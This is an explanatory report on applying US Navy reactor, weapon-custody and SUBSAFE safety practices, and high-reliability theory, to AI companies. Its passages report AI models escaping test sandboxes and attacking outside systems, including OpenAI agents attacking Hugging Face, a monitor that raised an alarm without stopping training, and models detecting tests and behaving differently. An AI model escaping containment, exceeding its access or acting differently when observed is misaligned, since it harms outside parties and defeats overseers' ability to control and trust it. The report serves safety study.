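# Applying military nuclear-safety practices to AI companies

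## The practices being borrowed and why AI companies are urged to adopt them

Military nuclear-safety practices are the organisational rules that the US Navy uses to run the reactors in its ships and the US armed forces use to guard their nuclear weapons. The rules settle who may do a dangerous job, who checks it, and what a crew does when the written instructions do not match the machine. Writers on AI safety have recommended them to AI companies for some years. Their calls became much stronger in the autumn of 2026, after a summer in which AI models escaped from test environments and attacked outside computer systems. It is hard to determine which part of each practice produces the safety, and whether that part would have any effect in a company that builds software.

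### What the rules have to prevent, and how well they have done

A reactor keeps producing heat after shutdown, so if the crew loses cooling, the fuel can melt and release radioactive material. This could happen at sea, with a hundred people sealed in the same hull, or in a foreign harbour. The custodians of nuclear weapons have to prevent theft, accidental detonation and use without a lawful order, while keeping the weapons ready in case such an order comes.

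The naval reactor safety record is very good, and the figures come from the people responsible for it. Williams (2026) reports in *Hyman Rickover and the Legacy of Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that the fleet has steamed more than 179 million miles with no reactor accident or radioactive release "that has harmed human health or the environment". Brandon Williams heads the National Nuclear Security Administration, the arm of the US Energy Department that supports the naval reactor programme alongside the Navy. Bowman (2003), then the programme's director, made much the same claim to Congress in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*, citing 128 million miles and 103 reactors in his charge, the same number as American power companies were then running.

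The phrase "that has harmed" does not rule out smaller events that harmed nobody. Miles are a slightly odd unit, since a submarine loitering on patrol runs its reactor while covering little distance. The record also covers only reactors, so it excludes the losses of two nuclear-powered submarines, USS Thresher in 1963 and USS Scorpion in 1968, which sank with everyone aboard.

Weapon custody has a messier history. In 1981, the Defense Department published a list of 32 accidents involving US nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. None caused a nuclear explosion, but when bombers crashed at Palomares in Spain and near Thule in Greenland, the conventional explosive in their bombs scattered plutonium over the surrounding area.

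### Three practices

Separation of duties means that different people, each with independent authority, do the work, set its standards and check compliance. In a submarine yard, the welder who joins a seawater pipe does not write the welding standard, and the inspector who accepts the joint does not answer to the welder's foreman.

Two-person control, also called dual control or the two-person rule, requires two authorised people for a dangerous act, each able to detect if the other does something wrong. For example, when a technician opens a warhead for maintenance, a second technician who knows the job, rather than a guard who only watches the door, must stand close enough to see a wrong move and stop it.

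Procedural compliance means following an approved written procedure step by step, and stopping if it does not fit the situation. A sailor starting a pump reads a step, does it and reads the next. If a gauge shows a pressure outside the range given in the procedure, the sailor stops and calls the supervisor. Bowman told Congress that his crews' compliance was "verbatim" but "not blind".

Separation of duties protects against an honest worker whose boss is pressing to meet a deadline, two-person control against a careless or malicious person acting alone, and written procedure against a competent operator's faulty memory. All of these practices assume that somebody can say beforehand what a wrong act looks like, which is possible for reactors, warheads and pipes. An inspector needs a welding standard, a second technician has to know the correct action, and whoever writes a pump procedure has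 to know the normal pressure.

### What an AI developer operates

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in stages. In the first stage, thousands of specialised chips process an enormous amount of text for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts the text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

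Much of that later training now uses the model as an agent, acting through tools such as a browser or a command line with little step-by-step instruction. The company confines the agent to a sandbox, a walled-off computing environment. The danger begins before the public gets the product, because an agent in training already runs commands on real computers and only the sandbox separates it from other people's computers.

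The developer also tests the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon, and for a tendency to deceive. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one triggers. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. Before any public release, the company often deploys the new model internally, and its own staff use it to write code and run experiments. To release the model, the company can either keep the weights on its own servers and sell access or let anyone download them.

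Most work at an AI company is harmless and easy to reverse. A programmer who breaks a web page, for example, can fix it within hours. There are fairly few moments when a single mistake or malicious act could do great harm.

| Moment | The act that does the harm | Can the company undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing or moving model weights | An insider or intruder copies them out | No |
| Starting or continuing a training run with agents | An engineer leaves a route from the sandbox to the internet, or nobody acts on an alarm | It can stop the run, but not reverse what the agents did outside |
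| Setting what the training rewards | A mistaken or planted change teaches the model a bad habit that the tests miss | Only after somebody notices, and then by retraining |
| Changing safeguards or permissions | Someone switches off monitoring, or gives an agent more access than its task needs | Yes, apart from what happened in the meantime |
| Releasing a model | A manager approves it in spite of a bad test result | Yes for a model on the company's servers, no for downloadable weights |

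An AI agent with the right permissions could commit several of these acts as easily as an employee could. The nuclear rules do not cover this because warheads do not have access permissions.

### How the proposal reached AI companies

The idea predates the current alarm. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside devoted a chapter to organisational risks. They used Challenger and Chernobyl to argue that disasters can happen without anyone intending harm, and they recommended that AI developers learn from organisations with long records of safe operation.

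Early in 2024 a former spacecraft test engineer made the naval comparison explicit in *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. The essay starts with the physicist Richard Feynman's inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while its engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5, so the managers' estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 1,500. They had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the boosters on earlier flights and had taken each safe return as proof that the erosion did not matter. *Reflections on safety* identifies the same habit in companies that build a larger model before evaluating its risks.

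The essay proposes that AI companies borrow from SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme for certifying that a submarine's hull will keep water out. The Navy set it up in 1963 after the loss of Thresher and has not lost a certified submarine since. The essay slightly overstates the evidence for the programme by attributing the sinking of the uncertified Scorpion to its missing certification, since the Navy never established why Scorpion sank. It also takes from SUBSAFE mainly a list of cultural principles, including a "questioning attitude" and "critical self-evaluation". An AI company could adopt both quickly without changing who has the power to stop a release. One principle on the list, a management structure with checks and balances, does concern that power, but the essay does not explain how the Navy's structure works. If SUBSAFE's safety comes from the certificate and the people entitled to refuse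 it, adopting the attitudes alone will not make AI companies as safe.

OpenAI, a leading developer, used similar language about itself in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that other safety-critical industries use to show that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and said that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

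Five days later David Robinson, a member of OpenAI's safety staff, said publicly that the company was not being careful enough. He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported that he announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, sees what goes wrong and then strengthens the safeguards.

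Robinson argues that a method that learns from failures will, by design, produce failures at intervals. He expects these failures to grow as models become more capable, until one is too large to learn from. He therefore thinks a company should arrange its work so that an ordinary human slip cannot turn into a disaster, as he believes nuclear plants have done. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do."

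*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a retelling by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Robinson could not recall a single colleague with hands-on experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. By contrast, Bowman's senior managers had on average more than 25 years in the naval programme. The article also describes a lapse that followed OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the later lapse, the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and somebody stopped the training run by hand two and a half hours later. A reactor's protection system would have shut it down automatically. An extra signature or inspector might not have helped with that failure, but an automatic cut-off would have, and a written procedure naming the person who must stop the run and how quickly might have too.

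An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Reuters responded that the company does "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". That claim has some support, since in the same week, as Constantin noted, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests. Defenders of iterative deployment could add that the failures so far have been survivable and have led to repairs, which is how the method is meant to work. The disagreement is over whether small failures will reliably come before large ones, and Robinson thinks nobody can count on that any longer. One of his reasons, reported in 中央社's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026), is that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested and may behave differently afterwards. Weld inspections don't have this problem, because X-raying a weld doesn't change how well it holds.

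According to the headline of Chen (2026), *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, Robinson wants regulation, but the words quoted beneath it, "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", describe how a company works. The headline has some basis, since 新智元 reports him concluding that the push for safety must come from outside the companies. He also wants a new science that would show whether a model makes safe choices when nobody is watching, which no reactor operator could supply, and he wants it before anyone builds much stronger systems.

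Two objections to borrowing these practices were in print before Robinson resigned. The Diplomat's *Rickover's Ghost* (2025) examined AUKUS, the pact under which Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines and to develop military AI and undersea drones with Britain and the United States. The article contrasts the submarines, which depend on a culture that tolerates no failure, with the AI and drones, which are developed through repeated experiment and failure. If that is right, an AI company that faithfully copied the reactor crews might be safe mainly because it had stopped producing anything new. Robinson might accept some slowdown in innovation, though his former employer presumably would not.

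The other objection is that AI has no agreed thresholds for acceptable risk. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, point out that the first nuclear risk analyses set thresholds for how much risk society had agreed to bear, and that engineers still judge dangerous systems against them. In their view, AI laboratories and some AI-safety organisations have used talk of an arms race to argue for looser thresholds. This seems to me the more damaging objection, because without a standard even a fully independent inspector can only offer an opinion.

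### Reactors, weapons and hulls

"Nuclear" covers at least three military activities, and they teach different lessons.

Naval Reactors, the joint Navy and Energy Department organisation that Admiral Hyman Rickover founded in 1948, is responsible for reactor operation. The danger is that an honest crew mishandles a machine whose physics is well understood. The main defences are careful selection of people (the director personally interviews every officer who enters the programme), constant training, detailed written procedures and near-continuous auditing. The closest equivalent in an AI company is running a large training job and responding to alarms.

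A nuclear weapon in custody mostly sits still, and the danger comes from people, such as a thief, a saboteur, or an officer acting without orders. The safeguards therefore include the two-person rule, locks that need a code from elsewhere, and screening of everyone with access. Guarding model weights is more like this than like running a reactor, yet Robinson and *Reflections on safety* both take their examples from outside weapon custody.

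SUBSAFE covers submarine construction, where a contractor can build a defect into a pipe or hull that nobody can see from outside months later. It relies on certification based on objective quality evidence, which means signed records showing that a piece of work met its requirement. OpenAI's safety cases and the decision to release a model fall into the same category.

Parts of the nuclear Navy organise safety in conflicting ways. SUBSAFE depends on checkers who are independent of the people doing the work. Bowman told Congress that safety at Naval Reactors was "mainstreamed", meaning that it was everybody's job rather than that of a separate department imposing its oversight on the rest. He did keep a small safety-analysis section, partly to verify that the organisation was not coming to accept threats to safety as normal. Robinson uses a third model, that of commercial power plants and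 busy airports, which are civilian businesses with customers and outside regulators.

Rickover distrusted attempts to borrow from his programme. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant, he told Congress, in testimony that Bowman read out again in 2003, that people always hoped he had some simple gimmick. "Trying to select one aspect as the key one will not work," he said, because each element depends on all the others. He knew the programme better than anyone, but he could not easily prove this, because the Navy has never run its reactors with one element removed. People who have compared many such organisations disagree about whether the parts can be separated.

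## What high-reliability theory claims and what its critics dispute

The academic dispute over organisations like Rickover's grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, which brought him before Congress in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had shut, and cooling water drained out through it. The operators, who had been trained to avoid overfilling the system, cut back the emergency water, and about half the core melted. Charles Perrow, a sociologist who wrote about the accident for the presidential commission, thought it was a mistake to blame them because nobody in the control room could have worked out in time what the plant was doing.

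### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and how tightly they are coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because the effects of a crack are well understood. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Normal accident theory is Perrow's claim that such systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody can foresee. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they rarely happen.

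He did not expect better management to solve this. The usual remedy is redundancy, meaning backups and extra safety devices, but each addition is another part that can interact with the rest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both sides of this debate in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, but they find him persuasive on this point and repeat one of his examples. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

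Perrow also argued that complexity and tight coupling require conflicting kinds of authority. A complex system needs people on site who are free to improvise, while a tightly coupled one needs everyone to follow central instructions immediately. He doubted that any organisation could do both, and concluded that society should not build systems that are both complex and tightly coupled where an accident would be catastrophic.

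Perrow classified research firms, like universities, as complex but loosely coupled. An AI company that trains agents on internet-connected computers probably no longer fits that description.

### What the Berkeley group saw at sea

In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that did hazardous work with few accidents. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts how La Porte, a former Marine Corps pilot, got the team aboard two aircraft carriers. They also studied air traffic control, the power grid of the Californian utility Pacific Gas & Electric, and the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Their answer to Perrow became the theory of high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for long periods with very few serious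 accidents.

The researchers relied on close observation. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts describe following USS Carl Vinson and USS Enterprise under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because they require a researcher to already know the basics of the organization.

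The researchers were puzzled to find that the crews were young, half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed every forty months or so. The manuals listed mistakes to avoid but did not explain how to make the whole ship work. Long-serving chief petty officers held much of that knowledge, and everyone above the most junior ranks was teaching one job while learning another. The researchers came to think that turnover helped. New officers kept questioning procedures that old chiefs defended, so the crew rechecked details that a settled workforce would have stopped noticing.

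Their best numbers concern the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. Separate teams set the gear's four engines by hand for each plane's speed and weight, and as many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings over the communications net, ready to react if one sounds wrong. By April 1987 Enterprise had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced personnel guessed that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. But crews did not have to report a wrong setting that somebody caught in time, so nobody knows how much of this record is due to listeners catching errors and how much to setters rarely making them.

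### Who decides when the tempo rises

An aircraft carrier has a steep hierarchy, and decisions in routine work follow it. Planning the next day's flying is less hierarchical. Officers from the squadrons, maintenance, fuel and weapons negotiate by telephone and in person, and appeal to a superior only when they can't agree.

During launches and landings there is no time for that. Even the lowest-ranked sailor who sees something wrong on the deck must suspend flight operations immediately, without asking anyone. Officers may criticise the decision afterwards, but they do not punish sailors for being wrong and often praise them publicly when they are right. More generally, Roberts reports that in emergencies and fast operations, the people with the relevant expertise make the decisions, whatever their rank. Managers watch and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. The ordinary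 hierarchy resumes when the pace slows.

The group's answer to Perrow's dilemma about authority is that the Navy centralises training and values so thoroughly that it can decentralise decisions. Dulac and colleagues point out that this delegation is limited, because the sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one, and the conditions for aborting are fairly simple. It is therefore much easier to give many people the authority to stop an operation than the authority to order one.

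### What the fieldwork could not show

The 1987 article concedes that the research was far from complete, particularly on comparisons with other organisations. More than thirty years into the field, Roberts goes further and admits that most of the research still "selects on the dependent variable". Researchers pick organisations they already believe to be reliable and then describe what those have in common. This method would not reveal whether accident-prone ships also had talkative radio nets and outspoken sailors.

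Roberts illustrates a related problem with an apocryphal story about an artillery drill just before the Second World War. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could explain why until a veteran of the previous war recognised that the man was holding the horses. Roberts thinks high-reliability organisations probably have leftover habits like this too, and her team could not have identified them because it did not know the organisations' histories. An AI company that copies an aircraft carrier's habits may copy some of these leftovers as well.

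The nearest thing to a comparison came when the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment, and the crew were unhappy with their own performance. This is some evidence that training time matters, though it comes from one ship that had no disaster. Accident totals are of limited help. Flight Safety Australia gives Navy figures of 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these are raw counts, not adjusted for hours flown, and the Navy also adopted angled decks and better landing aids over the same decades.

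### Five principles

Karl Weick, an organisational theorist who joined the Berkeley team early on, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to condense the findings into five principles. Dietterich (2018) lists the practices behind each principle in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*.

Preoccupation with failure means assuming that the system can break in ways nobody has seen yet. Staff report every mistake and anomaly and study near misses. They take a quiet period as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. At a refinery, they would investigate why a pump keeps failing instead of replacing it again.

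An organisation that is reluctant to simplify tries to keep considering several explanations of an event. It hires people with different backgrounds, rotates them between jobs and holds adversarial reviews, in which colleagues try to find flaws in the favoured explanation. Such arguments cause friction, so these organisations value interpersonal skill as highly as technical knowledge.

Sensitivity to operations requires a small group of people who always know what the system is doing and keep checking whether its known inputs explain its behaviour. In an aircraft carrier's combat centre, some people are "just watching", a role that an efficiency consultant might want to cut.

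Teams show commitment to resilience by practising for surprise. They recombine familiar procedures and form improvised groups to deal with problems nobody has rehearsed. On a carrier, this is easier because most officers can do several jobs besides their own.

Deference to expertise, the rule from the flight deck, means that the person who knows most makes the decision and anybody may halt operations. People share news of an anomaly across the whole organisation instead of up a fixed reporting line, in the hope that it reaches someone who understands the problem.

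Hospitals have built large programmes on this list. *High reliability organizations* (2019) observes that the principles are largely about changing how people think, and that an assessor could score an organisation on them before any serious failure. It also notes that Weick and Sutcliffe pass over factors that other writers strongly prioritise. A company could adopt all five principles, like the attitudes that *Reflections on safety* borrowed from SUBSAFE, without giving anyone independent the power to stop a release.

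### The critique from engineering

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who specialises in the safety of software-heavy systems, is the theory's best-known critic. She and her colleagues published a version of the critique in *Organization Studies* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009). The fuller 2011 paper begins with the definition of a high-reliability organisation that Roberts proposed in 1990, under which an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. But a hazardous plant could in principle fail in any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant could kill people daily and still qualify. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for the same activity over the same operating time, and they say carrier landings do rather badly on that measure.

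Their central objection is that the Berkeley group studied systems outside the category Perrow considered dangerous. Air traffic control is safe because its designers decoupled it, dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its planes. On this reading, the fieldwork supports Perrow, since the systems that were safe were loosely coupled. The objection suggests that an AI company should give slack priority over attitudes, for example by restricting what an agent can reach or by leaving enough time between a safety test and a release to act on the result.

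The people in these systems also "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", as La Porte and his co-author Paula Consolini wrote in 1991. Dulac and colleagues contrast this with the space shuttle, which had more than 4,000 components in its most critical categories and over 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with problems that engineers had not fully resolved. Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the external tank and still did not fully understand why. If reliable organisations need nearly full knowledge, advice drawn from them will be of little use to a builder who lacks that knowledge.

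The critics also argue that safety rarely conflicted with other goals on a peacetime carrier, whose job was mainly to launch and recover aircraft for training. The Navy could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. Most organisations have a main purpose other than safety, and their managers' statements don't reliably show which goal takes priority. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver counting down to a launch deadline for the space station, while insisting that safety came first.

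Part of the critics' evidence about wartime is weak. They cite the grounding of Enterprise and the 1988 shooting-down of an Iranian airliner by the cruiser USS Vincennes to show that combat reduces reliability. But Enterprise struck a rock off San Diego, and Rochlin and colleagues link the grounding to an overloaded training exercise, so it is a better example of schedule pressure than of combat.

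The last part of the critique separates reliability from safety. A component is reliable if it meets its specification, but a system can have an accident even when every component is reliable. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs, they produced a stray signal. The software, as designed, took the signal for touchdown and shut the engines off too early, and the lander crashed. The distinction also applies to people. The operators at Three Mile Island followed their training, and the accident still happened. An operator who prevents an accident by breaking a bad procedure is, in the critics' phrase, "unreliable but safe".

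Backups help mainly against random faults. They help less against common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail at once for one shared reason. For example, a Lockheed airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off each one. Most software accidents stem from mistaken requirements, so a backup program written to the same requirements will repeat the mistake.

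Dulac and colleagues do not accept Perrow's pessimism either. They argue that he considered only redundancy, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, loosen the coupling or fit an interlock. Engineers can provide lifeboats without foreseeing every way a ship can sink. Their own approach, Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts write down the constraints that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then trace who enforces each constraint, from the operator up to the legislature, and whether each enforcer receives accurate information about what is happening below.

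The water contamination in Walkerton, Ontario, is an example of what the analysis looks for. The province closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report contamination to the ministries. Officials continued to oversee the water system without reliable information about contamination. The contaminated water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven.

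The critics' model of the Columbia accident includes a feedback loop that should worry any fast-growing company. Success raises expectations, and the pressure to meet them cuts into safety work. Because accidents are rare, nothing bad happens for a while, and managers conclude that the cuts were harmless. The critics suggest having outsiders enforce safety standards so that budget and schedule pressures cannot weaken them. They cite applications of their method, STAMP, to the shuttle programme, drug safety and outpatient surgery, which show that analysts can use it. They do not report that accidents fell afterwards, so STAMP, like the high-reliability theory it would replace, has not been shown to reduce accidents.

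### What the defenders can answer

Rochlin tightened the definition in 1993, well before the critique appeared, and Roberts reprints his six criteria. The organisation may keep operating only if it stays highly reliable or safe, and it must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade safety for output, and it avoids learning its main task by trial and error, because the first error may leave no chance for another trial. It has to manage a complex technology in real time, and outsiders notice and criticise any decline almost at once. A plant with daily deaths would fail these criteria. An AI company that relies on iterative deployment would presumably fail them too, because it deliberately learns from its errors.

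The carrier evidence is also stronger than the critics allow. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the operation was so complex that nobody, on or off the ship, could know the content and sequence of every task. The Navy may thus have understood its machinery without being able to predict how its own organisation would behave. Safety and output also conflicted in peacetime, because the ship carried as many aircraft as possible even though a less crowded deck would have been safer. The defenders have much less to say about air traffic control. In a note to their own 1987 article, they write that controllers deliberately stay far from the limits of safe operation, with rules such as five-mile spacing.

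*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises a later attempt by Shrivastava and colleagues to reconcile the two theories, which they argue describe different stages in an organisation's life. At first people follow the procedures and the system is reliable. Each group then adapts the written procedure to its own convenience, which the organisational scholar Scott Snook calls practical drift. This does no harm until an emergency or an unusual mission requires the groups to work closely together again. Their habits no longer fit together, and Perrow's kind of accident happens. Shrivastava and colleagues add that an accident that is inevitable in theory may not happen within the system's service life.

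Organisations may plausibly drift away from high reliability, but explaining accidents this way makes high-reliability theory hard to refute. After any accident, a defender can reply that the organisation had already stopped being a high-reliability one. To rule that out, researchers would have to score organisations in advance and then see which ones had accidents. The carrier research showed that people can run a fast and dangerous operation very well when its technology changes slowly and they never stop training, which is a narrower finding than its reputation suggests. It offers little guidance on technology that its own makers do not understand.

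### How AI researchers took the theory up

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied the five principles to AI in a short note in 2018. He argued that in high-risk uses, an AI system should be judged together with the people around it, and that together they must work as a high-reliability organisation. The software should monitor its own behaviour and the team's for anomalies, and should have enough information about everyone's expertise to route a problem to the right person.

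Dietterich also concluded from the theory that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. South Wales Police had tried face recognition at 15 public events, catching 234 wanted people and raising 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of alerts were wrong. Dietterich could imagine a police force coping with this by having staff check every alarm, but not if the system ran on the body camera of an officer facing someone who might be armed. The rule is useful because it gives a reason to refuse a deployment even when the same model, with the same error rate, could be acceptable elsewhere.

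His last proposal was that AI should monitor the human team for complacency or hubris and have the power to halt operations. This resembles a sailor's right to stop flight deck operations, but the Navy has a fair idea of why a sailor would do so, and an AI company would be less sure of its AI's reasons.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, apply the debate to what they call prepotent AI, whose effects on the world humanity could not stop or reverse. Perrow's theory implies that people should expect catastrophe by default if AI makes the whole world one tightly coupled, complex system. The high-reliability literature suggests that well-managed hazardous systems can run for decades without incident. Critch and Krueger ask whether anyone could keep that up indefinitely, as prepotent AI would require. They suggest building useful systems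 that are not prepotent instead, which brings them close to Perrow on this point.

More recent work mostly borrows the principles without testing them. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) applies them to groups of AI agents, on the grounds that they have already reduced failures in human organisations. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs steps redundantly and takes the consensus answer, and matches each of the system's features to one of the five principles. It counts the consensus as deference to expertise. On a flight deck the phrase means nearly the opposite, because one sailor who has seen the problem overrules everyone who has not. A vote also gives no protection against an error that all the voters share, like the one that affected all three engines over Miami.

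Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, at least collected data, though about papers rather than companies. He draws on high-reliability engineering to propose rules of evidence for safety research. In a pilot, he checked ten alignment papers against five markers of good practice. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With a single coder and ten papers, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still be low for a field whose results companies use to justify releases.

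Nobody appears to have published a study of whether AI companies that follow the five principles more closely have fewer accidents. Such a study would need trustworthy information about what happens inside the companies. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), there is not yet a way to confirm that their safety and security claims are accurate, so a researcher today would have to rely largely on the companies' own accounts.

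## Separation of duties in the submarine programme and in AI companies

The five principles of high-reliability theory do not specify who may block a dangerous job. The US Navy had to decide this for its submarines in 1963, after it lost USS Thresher.

### The loss of Thresher

Thresher, the first of a new class of quiet, deep-diving nuclear submarines, sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963 about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing 112 Navy personnel and 17 civilians. Sullivan, who was then in charge of the technical requirements for submarine safety, gave Congress the Navy's account of the loss in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

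Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the work did not delay the ship. About 20 of the joints, or 14 per cent, were substandard. If the rest were no better, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad joints. That estimate is rough, because even a random sample of 145 would be compatible with anything from about 270 to 610 bad joints. This sample was not random, since the yard tested only the joints that fit its schedule.

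The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room, and that the crew could not reach the equipment to stop the water. Salt spray short-circuited electrical gear, the reactor shut down, and the boat lost propulsion. As a last resort, the crew tried to blow the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air lines probably froze and blocked them. Sullivan conceded that nobody knows the exact cause. Bruce Rule, an acoustics analyst who testified to the 1963 inquiry, later argued from sound recordings that an electrical failure came first. Whichever failure came first, the yard had found that one joint in seven was bad and had let the boat go to sea with more than 2,800 joints unchecked by ultrasound.

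### Three offices and one waiver

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme has to keep water out of the boat and ensure that a flooding boat can get back to the surface. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and reactor safety. Engineers identify the pipes, valves and structures that matter for SUBSAFE's two aims, and the strict rules apply only to those parts.

Three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, share the work. The programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule and must also meet the safety requirements. The technical authority writes those requirements through engineers who each hold a formal warrant for a particular subject. The safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does the work, including headquarters.

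Suppose a yard finds that a valve casting is slightly thinner than the drawing allows, and a replacement would take four months. The programme manager, whose schedule is at stake, can ask for a waiver but cannot grant one. The request goes to the engineer who holds the warrant for that kind of part. The engineer works out how much strength the casting has lost and what could happen at depth, discusses it with the other two offices, and accepts or refuses the risk. Sullivan's own engineering directorate makes the final decision on the technical requirements. If the engineer agrees, the Navy keeps the signed waiver in the boat's safety records for as long as the boat is in service.

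Someone can raise the casting again when the boat is ready for sea. The programme manager must present the whole file to a senior certifying official, with the technical authority and the safety office in the room. Any of them can raise a problem and stop the process until it is resolved. The official must settle any dissent and confirm that everyone agrees before signing. Naval Reactors handles dissent more formally. Bowman described a register of agreements and dissents on each proposed action, and said that when his staff disagreed, they presented both sides to him in person. After the sea trials, SUBSAFE requires a second review before the boat may operate without restrictions.

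Designers and senior managers from the Navy and the contractors routinely join those sea trials. Someone who approves a thin casting may therefore soon be aboard a submerged submarine that contains it.

The most important part of this separation seems to be the default, which keeps a SUBSAFE boat in harbour unless three offices agree that it may leave. The engineer who rules on the waiver has no launch date to meet. In many companies, the default is to release a product unless somebody objects strongly enough.

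The offices are independent of each other, but not of the Navy. After a major overhaul, the official who certifies the submarine also heads the directorate that includes both the safety office and the technical representative present at the certification.

Dividing the work also creates a danger. In May 1969 the unfinished submarine Guitarro sank beside a pier in California because two groups of shipyard workers were filling its tanks with water, and neither knew what the other was doing. A company that splits safety among several teams still needs somebody who can see all of their work.

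### What the loss record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion, which was not certified. At the old rate it would have lost about 21 by now, so luck cannot explain the difference.

The old rate is a poor baseline, though, because many of those boats were primitive by later standards or sank during the world wars. From the end of the Second World War to 1963, the Navy lost three submarines: Cochino after battery explosions, Stickleback after a collision, and Thresher. At that rate, it would still have lost ten or eleven more since 1963. But SUBSAFE covers neither fires nor collisions, so it might not have saved Cochino or Stickleback.

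Over the same years, the Navy also replaced its diesel boats with nuclear ones and trained their crews differently. Britain's Royal Navy, which has a smaller fleet, has lost no submarine at sea since HMS Affray in 1951, twelve years before SUBSAFE. The American record is good evidence that the Navy did something right after 1963, but it is weak evidence of how much SUBSAFE contributed to the improvement, and even weaker evidence of how much the three offices did.

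### The review of the 1980s

One of those offices, the safety and quality assurance office, was not independent at first. The Navy audited submarine work from 1963 but made the office a separate organisation only in September 1985, after headquarters had ordered an evaluation of the whole programme. No certified submarine sank during those 22 years.

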